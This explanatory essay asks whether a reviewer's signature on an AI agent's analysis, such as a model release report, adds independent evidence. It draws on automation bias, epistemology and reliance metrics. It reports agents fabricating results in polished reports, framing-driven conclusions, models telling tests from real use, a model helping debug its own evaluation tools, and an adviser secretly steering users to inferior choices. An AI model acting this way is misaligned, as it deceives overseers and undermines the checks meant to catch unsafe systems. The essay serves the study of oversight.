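# Whose reasoning is it when a person signs off on a model-assisted analysis?

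## What is a human signature on a model's analysis supposed to show?

A sign-off is a reviewer's recorded approval of an analysis, which other people treat as evidence that someone judged the analysis and found it sound. Auditors sign company accounts and engineers sign structural calculations. Most people who use these documents cannot redo the work, so they rely on the signature. This custom developed when people did the analysis, often including the signer. AI models now do much of this work, and the reviewer may first see the analysis as a finished draft.

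A signature also establishes who has to answer for the document if it turns out to be wrong, even if the signer read nothing. Whether it gives readers any information about the conclusion is a separate and harder question.

### What the model has settled before the reviewer starts

By late 2026, model-assisted analysis usually means working with an agent, an AI model that writes and runs code, reads files and carries out many steps by itself. The AI company Anthropic reported in a 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

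*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) lists the choices that agents and human analysts both face when analysing data, such as picking the variables and the statistical model, deciding which data points to leave out, and choosing which findings to highlight. But an agent can run a great many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply, and the paper's main concern is that this makes selective analysis much easier to do and much harder to detect.

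The selection need not be deliberate. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents analysed identical medical data under differently framed requests, and the framing shifted their conclusions. The experimenters then told one model, GLM-5.2, to estimate the total effect of an exposure on disease. In a further variant, they added that follow-up visits and medication use were measured after the exposure. Adjusting for such variables can remove part of the harm the analyst is trying to measure. Even with this guidance, gaps remained between the model's results under different framings.

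Some failures can't be seen in the finished text. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some of their pilot runs ended in confidently worded reports with entirely invented results. In others, the agent recalled published findings from its training data and never analysed the dataset. In response, the researchers added a second model to audit every run by reading its full transcript, including code and intermediate outputs. A reviewer who receives only the report lacks these records, which the researchers regard as critical for checking that a reported number matches something the code computed.

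A human signature is usually meant to reassure readers that the agent ran the numbers and the expert decided what to measure, how to read ambiguous evidence and what to do next. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this division of labour as the common assumption and tests it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the underlying paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, points out that judgment calls are a growing part of expert work as models take over tasks with checkable answers. It warns that if experts also defer to models on these calls, the models' leanings will settle consequential questions, including some in AI safety research.

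### A release report to sign

Suppose an analyst's employer is about to release a new AI system, and an AI agent has written the release report. The agent chose the safety tests, ran them, discarded the runs it judged faulty, calculated the failure rates and drafted the conclusion that the system is safe to release. The analyst has a few days to review the report and decide whether to sign it. If she signs, the managers who decide on the release, and perhaps a regulator, will assume that a competent person judged whether the system is safe.

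Suppose the agent ran 1,000 trials of a test for dangerous behaviour and threw out 40 of them as technical failures. In the remaining 960 the system misbehaved 3 times, so the report gives a rate of 0.3%. If those 40 trials crashed because the system was tampering with the test, they belong in the count, and the rate is 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%. The report's arithmetic is correct either way, but the rate depends on the agent's earlier judgment about which trials to exclude, which the report may cover in half a sentence in an appendix.

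Developers already publish documents of this kind, called system cards, with their major models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the model's safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations". A reviewer of a release report has to sign a similar statement.

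Models also take part in the testing. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, highlights Anthropic's admission that its staff, under time pressure, used the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic itself named the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it.

Agents can do whole research projects too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents devise and train fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the best of these fixes beat what 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours each. They chose failures that public benchmarks can score, partly because other researchers had argued that flawed human judgment lets an automated researcher's errors through on tasks that are hard to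 supervise. The release report is closer to those hard-to-supervise tasks. Benchmarks can score parts of it, but not the verdict "safe to release", which the analyst has to check.

The evidence she reviews is also getting worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Outside reviewers may have even less evidence than she does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's risk report when they assessed it for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions. Readers need a statement like this to judge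 how much weight to give an approval, because a signature alone doesn't tell them how the review was done.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Psychology has names for two ways in which the analyst's judgment could end up where the agent's draft put it.

Anchoring is the influence of a first-seen value or view on a later judgment. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the standard account, argues that people often estimate by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust too little. In the paper's demonstration, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then gave their own estimates, with a median of 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

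The 0.3% in the release report is a far better number than one from a wheel, and the analyst has good reason to start from it. That makes the effect harder to spot in her case, because it is sensible for her to move some way towards that figure.

Her own checking can anchor her as well. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw the numbers written from 8 down to 1, and 512 in the group that saw them written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, which is similar to spot-checking the opening pages of a report.

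People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen, which the same paper attributes to anchoring. Most subjects preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, than on a single draw with a 50% chance. A safety conclusion often depends on a similar chain, in which the tests have to measure the right thing, the exclusions have to be justified, and so on. A reviewer can judge each step likely to hold and still sign a conclusion that has no more than a 50% chance of being right.

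Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. The concept comes from research on aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators supervised automatic systems that rarely failed. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely when it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

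*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation without checking it elsewhere, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The analyst commits the first kind of error if she accepts the 0.3% without opening the discarded trials, and the second if she never asks about a hazard that the agent did not test for. Earlier research summarised in the review suggests that automation bias is more likely when output is hard to verify and when the system is usually accurate. Both conditions apply here, since the release report is inherently hard to verify and a good agent is usually accurate.

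Organisations often respond to worries about AI by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system proposes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias undermines this arrangement by reducing the user's ability to meaningfully control the system.

### Why agreement proves little

If the analyst agrees with the agent that the system is safe, her signature doesn't show how she reached that view. She may have gone through the tests and come to the same verdict, weighed the agent's reasons and found them good, or read the verdict and adopted it.

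Suppose an agent and a reviewer work separately on yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or 98.8%. A reviewer who copies the agent's answers agrees with it 100% of the time, but the shared answer is right only 90% of the time, so her agreement adds no evidence that the answer is correct. A manager who judged reviewers only by their rate of agreement with the agent would rate the one who copies more highly.

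Tversky and Kahneman described the general form of this mistake. People grow more confident when their inputs are consistent, but inputs are often consistent because they are redundant, and predictions from redundant inputs are less accurate than predictions from independent inputs of the same quality.

Analyses can agree because they share a source, even when no human is involved. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the models that helped evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same thing can happen across a profession. When Anthropic published the first results from a 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, it raised the possibility that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape what everyone believes about the economy and society. A hundred people might then sign analyses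 that agree because they all used a model that tends to make the same choices.

### The arithmetic of a signature

How much a signature adds depends on how often the reviewer signs right analyses and how often she signs wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the agent's release reports are right, meaning that their conclusion about safety is true. Of 1,000 reports, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the analyst signs 95% of the right ones, she signs 855. The value of her signature then depends on how many of the 100 wrong ones she also signs.

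| Share of wrong reports she signs | Right reports signed | Wrong reports signed | Signed reports that are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 90.0% | 1 |
| 50% | 855 | 50 | 94.5% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 855 | 20 | 97.7% | 4.75 |

In the top row a signed report is right exactly as often as an unread one, and the signature adds nothing. In general, if *p* is the share of the model's analyses that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the reviewer signs and *b* the share of wrong ones that she signs, then

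P(right, given signed) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The ratio *a*/*b* is the signature's likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely she is to sign a right report than a wrong one. Her signature multiplies the odds that a report is right by this ratio. Those odds are 9 to 1 before anyone signs, so a ratio of 4.75 raises them to 42.75 to 1, which is the 97.7% probability in the bottom row.

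Since *a* cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*b*. If a reviewer signs half of the wrong reports, her signature can at most double the odds that a report is right, even if she signs every right one. Raising *a* from 95% to 100% lifts the middle row only from 94.5% to 94.7%. How much a signature shows therefore depends mainly on how often the reviewer refuses wrong analyses. Frequent refusals add nothing if she refuses right and wrong reports equally often. A reviewer who turns down half of each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

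Her approval rate shows little of this, and it shows less as models improve. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer in the top row signs 95% of all reports and the reviewer in the bottom row signs 94.25%. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which reports were wrong, and for a release report they may find out late or never. Experimenters avoid this problem by using material with known answers, and they find that the rate at which people accept wrong answers varies a good deal.

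The figure for *b* is also an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose half of the 100 wrong reports contain plain slips, and the analyst signs 5% of these. The other half rest on a bad judgment call, like discarding the 40 trials, and she signs 95% of those. Her overall *b* is 50%, which makes her signature useful according to the table. But 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong reports she signs rest on bad judgment calls. She signs such reports as often as correct ones, so for a reader worried about bad judgment calls, her likelihood ratio is 1.

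A better model may also raise *b*, because research on automation bias suggests that accurate systems make people less watchful. Suppose the agent improves from 90% to 95% right. That halves its errors, but signed reports are no more accurate than before if the analyst's *b* rises from 20% to about 42%. If she trusts the agent so much that she signs wrong reports as readily as right ones, 95% of signed reports are right, down from 97.7% under the worse model.

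## When is a conclusion the reviewer's own?

A reviewer's judgment can be "her own" in two senses. It is independent if it adds evidence beyond the model's verdict, and she owns it if she holds it for reasons she understands and can answer for. Either can be true without the other, so a good account of her reasons doesn't show that her signature gives a reader new evidence.

### Four ways to approve one report

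Take the release report again, in which the agent discarded 40 of 1,000 trials as technical failures and concluded that the system is safe. The analyst approves it. Her approval could be any of these:

| | Had the report been wrong, she would have refused | Had the report been wrong, she would still have signed |
|---|---|---|
| She grasps the reasons | Independent and grasped | Persuaded |
| She does not grasp them | Independent but not articulated | Rubber-stamped |

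In the top left case, she opens the logs of the 40 trials, sees that a server failed in each one, and can explain why such trials shouldn't be counted. If the system had been tampering with the test, she would have seen it in the same logs.

An analyst with years of testing experience might instead skim the logs and feel that these are ordinary crashes, without being able to say why. If her feelings about logs have usually been right, her approval gives a reader some reason to trust the conclusion, but it is little help to a manager who wants to know her reasons.

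The persuaded analyst reads the agent's argument for excluding the 40 trials, which is that they all ended with the error code of an overloaded server. She considers whether this is a good reason, decides that it is, and can defend the exclusion to anyone who asks. But she took the error codes from the agent, and the argument would have convinced her just as well if the agent had misreported them. Rubber-stamping is plain deference, in which she accepts the conclusion because the agent gave it, without weighing the reasons.

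Most real reviews fall somewhere between these. The same reviewer can be independent of the agent for one type of mistake and depend on it entirely for another. An analyst persuaded by the agent's argument would probably have objected to a bad one, so her approval is some evidence against errors visible in the argument, but none against errors in its assumptions.

A conclusion can be correct without being the reviewer's own. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that responsible judgment requires a person to be the causal source of her own verdicts. On this view, an assistant that supplies a conclusion replaces the user's judgment, even if the conclusion is correct.

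### When does a second verdict count?

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Two of them agree and the third differs, which seems a good reason to side with the two, until the student learns that one of the two copied from the other. Barnett argues that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. A copier who double-checks every answer but never changes one is as predictable as a copier who checks nothing. If the copier catches and corrects half the mistakes, his agreement provides some evidence that an answer is right.

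Working separately does not guarantee independence. Barnett also describes millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which they all apply without error. Even if they have never met, their unanimous verdict is right only 90% of the time. An analyst who goes through the 40 trials herself, using the agent's definition of a technical failure, is in a similar position. Her agreement confirms that the agent applied its definition correctly, but not that the definition was good.

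Two accurate people will often agree because both are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't show dependence. Barnett's condition for complete independence allows for this. The analyst's verdict is independent of the agent's if the agent's calling the system safe makes her no more likely to call it safe, both when the system is safe and when it is unsafe.

### What it is to believe for a reason

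Deciding whether a conclusion is the reviewer's own requires a different concept, the basing relation. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use this term for the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that a person can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for some other reason. For example, the analyst may have read a sound justification for the exclusions and yet believe the system is safe only because the agent's last ten reports turned out well.

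Some causes of a belief aren't the believer's reasons for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Similarly, a report's fluency could cause a reviewer to approve it without being one of the reviewer's reasons for approving it.

On causal accounts of basing, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains the belief in the right way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her is part of the cause of his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for the belief. Similarly, a 60-page appendix on the discarded trials might lead the analyst to approve the analysis by wearing them out. Philosophers have found it hard to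 say exactly which ways of causing a belief count. Ru Ye suggests that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief, which would rule out an approval caused by exhaustion.

According to doxastic accounts, believing that a reason is a good one for her conclusion is enough to make a person's conclusion rest on it. The usual counterexample is Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader tells him. When the leader tells him that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this too. It would be strange to say that all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God.

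An analyst who accepts an agent's verdict, and also its assurance that the evidence is strong, resembles Ezekiel. Keith Allen Korcz's account, which combines the causal and doxastic approaches, handles such cases by requiring that a person see a reason as good because of the reason and the belief themselves, not because someone else said it was. This seems the right requirement for sign-off, because it separates an analyst who has looked at the error codes and seen why they matter from one who can only report that the agent called them convincing.

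### Would she have signed if the agent had argued the opposite?

The counterfactual test is to reverse the agent's verdict, leave the facts about the system alone, and see whether the approval reverses too. It resembles what Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief when they lose that reason. Nobody can run the test on one analyst and one report, because she can't read the same report fresh a second time, but researchers can run it on groups of people by varying which option the model favours.

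A reviewer can pass the test and still miss an error. An analyst convinced that everything her employer builds is safe would reach the same verdict whatever the agent argued, and so would one who works alone but uses the same faulty definition of a technical failure. To know whether a signature is a check, a reader needs the opposite experiment, in which the agent's verdict stays the same and the facts change. Here, that means asking whether the analyst would have signed if the 40 trials really had been tampering and the agent had still called them crashes.

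A careful reviewer can also fail the test for good reasons. An agent arguing that the system is unsafe might point out that most of the discarded trials came from a single scenario. That is relevant, and a reviewer who changes her mind on hearing it has done nothing wrong. *Irrelevant Influences* discusses factors that shape people's beliefs without bearing on whether they are true, such as the community they grew up in. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side the agent argues, the result is such a factor, but the facts the agent then brings up do bear on whether the system is safe. A reversed approval therefore shows that the model made the difference, but not whether the reviewer deferred or was persuaded.

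### Can she meet an objection the agent did not supply?

Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, describe a graduate student who uses a language model to draft the argument of a review article and then polishes the wording. The text is coherent, but she struggles to defend its central argument when asked, because the reasoning wasn't hers. The grasp test is meant to detect this failure in a reviewer. The objection used in the test has to come from outside the report, since a thorough agent will have included replies to the obvious objections, and anyone can repeat those replies.

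A colleague might ask the analyst why 31 of the 40 server failures happened in the same scenario. If she understands the case for exclusion, she will see why this matters and how to settle it, for instance by checking whether that scenario puts a heavier load on the server. If she only adopted the verdict, she can do no more than point back to the report or ask the agent, and she would be deferring again if she passed on its reply without weighing it.

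People can defend a belief well even when they hold it for other reasons. In Keith Lehrer's example, a superstitious lawyer has a client accused of eight murders. The lawyer believes that the client is innocent of the eighth because he read it in his cards. He then works out a complicated argument that proves it, and recognises that it does, but the case is so horrific that the argument alone could never have convinced him. He would easily pass the grasp test. Lehrer thinks the argument can give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing if the belief comes only from the cards. The same doubt applies to an analyst who signs because she trusts the agent but can quickly build a defence when challenged.

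Reasons that someone finds after forming a belief can still become her own reasons for it, because on many causal accounts a reason can sustain a belief that it didn't produce. An analyst who works through the logs a week after signing may fully own the conclusion by the time anyone questions her. But anyone who acted on her signature during that week relied on a conclusion she hadn't yet checked.

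The test also wrongly fails the experienced tester whose verdicts are reliable but who can't explain them. It passes the persuaded analyst who received false error codes, because she fully understands the argument, even though she lacks access to the facts. The test is an imperfect measure of ownership and can't replace a measure of independence.

### Why deference might be wrong in itself

Readers learn nothing from a rubber stamp. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that rubber-stamping can also wrong the people a decision affects and damage the decision-maker's agency.

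They divide automation bias by what people do with contrary evidence. In the weak form, an operator negligently follows the system without consulting available evidence. In the strong form, the operator looks at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38.

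Jovchevski and colleagues hold that the strong form involves epistemic deference, which they define as treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own "simply because it comes from that agent". Such deference threatens a person's agency most clearly when she acts against her own beliefs. In their example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long smoking history. The radiologist knows that both are warning signs but still discharges the patient because a decision-support system labelled the nodule benign.

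They admit that this argument doesn't apply to a radiologist who is unsure of herself and sincerely trusts the system more. For her, they look at what happens over time. One mistake by the system needn't shake her trust, but if she keeps giving up correct judgments for wrong outputs and trusts it as much as ever, there is reason to doubt that she can still revise her beliefs. Employers can contribute to this by making staff write a lengthy justification whenever they depart from the system's advice, because staff may then stop believing they have the standing to decide.

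The second argument is that the reviewer has a duty to justify the decision by the facts of the case. Institutions keep a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions so that someone exercises moral judgment and can justify the outcome to the people it affects. An operator who says she saw evidence against the output but accepted it because the system has usually been right has explained why she trusts the system, but she hasn't justified this particular decision. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error made this way is morally worse than the same error made by a machine that was openly given the authority to decide.

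The argument from duty comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and is strongest where lives are at stake. That probably includes a report on whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities, but probably not a sales forecast. The paper also accepts that deference can be rational when a system far outperforms people at a task they can't verify. Its standard for operators is "deliberative ownership", which means they must reflect critically before endorsing the action but may still follow the system afterwards. An analyst who relied on the agent's false error codes could meet this standard and approve an unsafe system with a clear conscience.

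### Is there anything wrong with being convinced?

People get nearly all their expertise from others. Doctors learn from textbooks they didn't write, and nobody thinks less of their diagnoses for it. If the agent's argument is good and the analyst accepts it because it is good, she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, goes further and defends deference. He argues that a layperson who has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief can therefore have good reasons to hold it too, even if the layperson couldn't follow the expert's evidence. People who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Science depends on the same trust. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, and the authors then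 analysed it in five geographic groups. Many of them wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was arrived at.

This is a good defence of persuasion, and in some circumstances of deference. It shows that the analyst can be rational in believing a conclusion she learned from the agent, and that the conclusion can be fully hers. But it doesn't restore the independent check because, as Hardwig himself points out, the layperson's evidence supports the claim that the expert knows what he is talking about. It isn't further evidence for what the expert says. If one expert has evidence for a conclusion and another has evidence against it, a layperson who sides with the first adds no weight to that side.

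The same goes for a release decision. Suppose an outside tester says the system is unsafe, while the agent and an analyst who relied on it say it is safe. The managers have one opinion on each side. If the analyst understood and accepted the agent's argument, the managers also know that a competent reader found it convincing, which is some evidence for it, but they still have only one source for the error codes.

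Hardwig's chain of trust also has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The physicists could rely on each other because some group had done each part of the work. Whether an AI agent has done its part needs checking, because agents have sometimes written up results without analysing the data. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), legitimate reliance on a tool depends on sufficiently understanding what it does and what it can't do.

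Even well-founded deference can deprive readers of information. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the analyst, working alone, in 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34% of cases, and the agent will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. If she only wants to be right, she should adopt its verdict every time. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this track-record argument for letting an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons. Deferring raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%, but her signature then gives readers no second opinion. If she had also reported her own verdict, readers would have learned that the agent is right about 95% of the time when the two agree and only about 79% of the time when they don't.

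Lange wants users to treat the AI's output as one reason among their own, not as a replacement for all of them. Lange also wants them not to defer when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when the system shows recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system may not have considered. The last condition matters even for someone who defers completely. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes complete deference to an adviser as, roughly, believing what she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. If an engineer has told the analyst that the test server was idle on the day of the 40 failures, the analyst has to ask what the agent would have concluded had it known this, even if the analyst trusts the agent entirely.

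## How can the model's share in a judgment be measured?

Managers who have only the signed release report can't tell how much of its verdict came from the agent. They have to compare the analyst's verdict with the agent's verdict, her view before she read the report, the correct answer, or the verdicts that similar analysts reach when the agent argues the other way. These comparisons measure different things, so an analyst can look independent by one and dependent by another.

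Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent work on how people use AI advice in decisions, found three different concepts of reliance in common use and clear gaps in what studies measure.

### Agreement and overrides

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final verdicts that match the model's / all verdicts

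The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer kept the model's proposal, and the override rate is the share in which the reviewer rejected or replaced it. Both are easy to calculate for any approval system that stores the model's proposal and the final decision.

Suppose Ada and Ben each review 100 yes-or-no verdicts by an agent, and each ends up agreeing with 80 of them. Ada had reached all 80 of those verdicts herself before she saw the agent's answers. Ben had reached only 50 of them, and switched to the agent's answer in the other 30 after seeing it. Both have an agreement rate of 80% and an override rate of 20%, but the agent changed none of Ada's verdicts and 30 of Ben's.

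Frequent overrides don't show independence either. The model's influence even causes some of them, as when a reviewer who distrusts the model drops her own view because the model's output matches it.

Some researchers calculate how often people agree with the model separately for its right and wrong answers. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio of a signature, which measures how strongly an approval indicates that the model is right. But *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rates don't show whether the model influenced the person, who may have held the same view before seeing the advice.

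### Estimates before and after advice

Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer, show them the model's, and ask again. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst expects a repeat of the safety tests to find 40 failures. The agent predicts 80, and she settles on 70. She has moved 30 failures toward the agent's prediction, out of a gap of 40, so the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the agent's.

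Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, so an analyst who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 10, also scores 0.75. With the signs kept, she scores −0.75. The measure also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 79, is advised 80 and ends at 82 has a weight of 3, while the weight for someone who starts at 80 is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A group average of 0.5 could mean either that everyone moved halfway to the model's figure or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it.

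A weight of 0.75 doesn't show whether the analyst examined the agent's reasons and found them good or just assumed that the agent must know better.

Asking for a first estimate also changes the behaviour under study. An analyst who has written one down has already thought about the problem and has her own figure to anchor on and defend. She may therefore move less towards the model's answer than a colleague who starts from a finished draft, as most real reviewers do.

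In ordinary work, a person may have no first view to record. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on Anthropic's trial with analysts and a coding agent, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. Many participants probably had no opinion yet. The agent's influence on them could be total, but the weight of advice can't be calculated without an initial view.

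For yes-or-no answers, the corresponding measure is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as:

switch fraction = switches to the model's answer / cases of initial disagreement

Ben switched in 30 of the 50 cases where he disagreed with the agent, or 60%. Ada switched in none of her 20, or 0%. This measure distinguishes the two reviewers, who looked alike when judged by agreement rate.

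People also change their minds when they reconsider a question on their own, so a before-and-after study needs a comparison group. Sabour, Liu and colleagues included one in an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Their 233 participants rated four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, one was secretly instructed to promote an inferior option, and one had the same instruction plus established influence tactics.

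The advisers with the hidden instruction multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect.

### Scoring against the right answer

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction takes account of whether the model was right. When researchers know the correct answer, they can separate switches from wrong to right from switches from right to wrong. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures of appropriate reliance on this distinction, first in a 2022 paper and then in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

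relative AI reliance = wrong-to-right switches / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions before she sees the agent's answers, with these results:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst first right | 65 | 10 |
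| Analyst first wrong | 20 | 5 |

She then sees the agent's answers. In the 20 cases where she was wrong and the agent right, she switches 15 times, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the 10 cases where she was right and the agent wrong, she keeps her answer 4 times, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. If she changes none of her other answers, she gains 15 right answers and loses 6, and her accuracy rises from 75% to 84%.

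The advice made her more accurate, but it also made her agreement weaker evidence that the agent was right. Before she saw the agent's answers, hers matched 65 of its 85 right ones (76%) and 5 of its 15 wrong ones (33%), a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Afterwards, hers matched 80 of the right ones (94%) and 11 of the wrong ones (73%), and the ratio fell to 1.3.

Both of Schemmer's measures are necessary, because a person who always switches to the model's answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, while a person who never switches scores the reverse. Each measure uses only a fraction of the data. The analyst's 40% for self-reliance comes from 10 of her 100 answers. Keeping her own answer in two more of those cases would have made it 60%, and in two fewer, 20%. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, which leaves fewer cases for measuring self-reliance.

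Both measures also require knowing the correct answer. Experimenters know it for an X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis, but not for the verdict of a release report.

### Four studies of doctors

Campagner and colleagues applied a set of such measures to four earlier studies in which clinicians made diagnoses with AI support. They count 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions across the studies, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans, and seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. Twenty-one medical professionals classified 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 274 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the bowel. In all four studies, participants recorded their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI systems were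 right in 70% to 80% of cases.

| Study | Final answers matching the AI's | Answers changed after AI support | Influence index | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 9 per 100 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 7 per 100 |
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 3 per 100 |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 1 per 100 |

The last column is a calculation from the paper's figures on how many changes were for the better and how many for the worse.

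The orthopaedists in the X-ray study and the radiologists in the MRI study ended up agreeing with the AI about equally often, in about 72% and 71% of cases, but its advice affected their answers differently. In the X-ray study, 19% of all answers changed to match the AI's and 5% changed away from it, so the orthopaedists must have agreed with the AI in about 58% of cases before they saw its advice. In the MRI study, 3% of answers changed in each direction, so agreement stayed at about 71%. The advice therefore raised agreement by about 14 percentage points in the X-ray study and produced no net change in the MRI study.

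The influence index measures this as the agreement between the final answers and the AI's, minus the agreement between the first answers and the AI's, with both corrected for chance matches. On a yes-or-no question where half the answers would match by chance, first-answer agreement of 58% becomes (58 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.16, and final-answer agreement of 72% becomes 0.44. The difference is 0.28, close to the 0.27 the paper reports for the X-ray study.

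Measures of reliance did not capture how much the AI's influence differed between some of the studies. The paper's score for appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people adopted right advice or avoided a wrong answer. If they already agreed with the AI, the case counts only when their confidence rose after right advice or fell after wrong advice. The scores were similar for X-rays (0.46), endoscopy (0.51) and ECGs (0.52), although the influence index was twice as high for X-rays as for endoscopy.

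An average can also hide differences within a study. Among ECG readers who saw the AI's diagnosis before any explanation, the index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts.

A high index doesn't mean the influence was good. The orthopaedists with lower average confidence had an index of 0.46, the highest of any group in the X-ray study, yet they made slightly more changes for the worse than for the better. The whole study had only seven participants and 84 decisions, so this result suggests a risk but doesn't establish a pattern.

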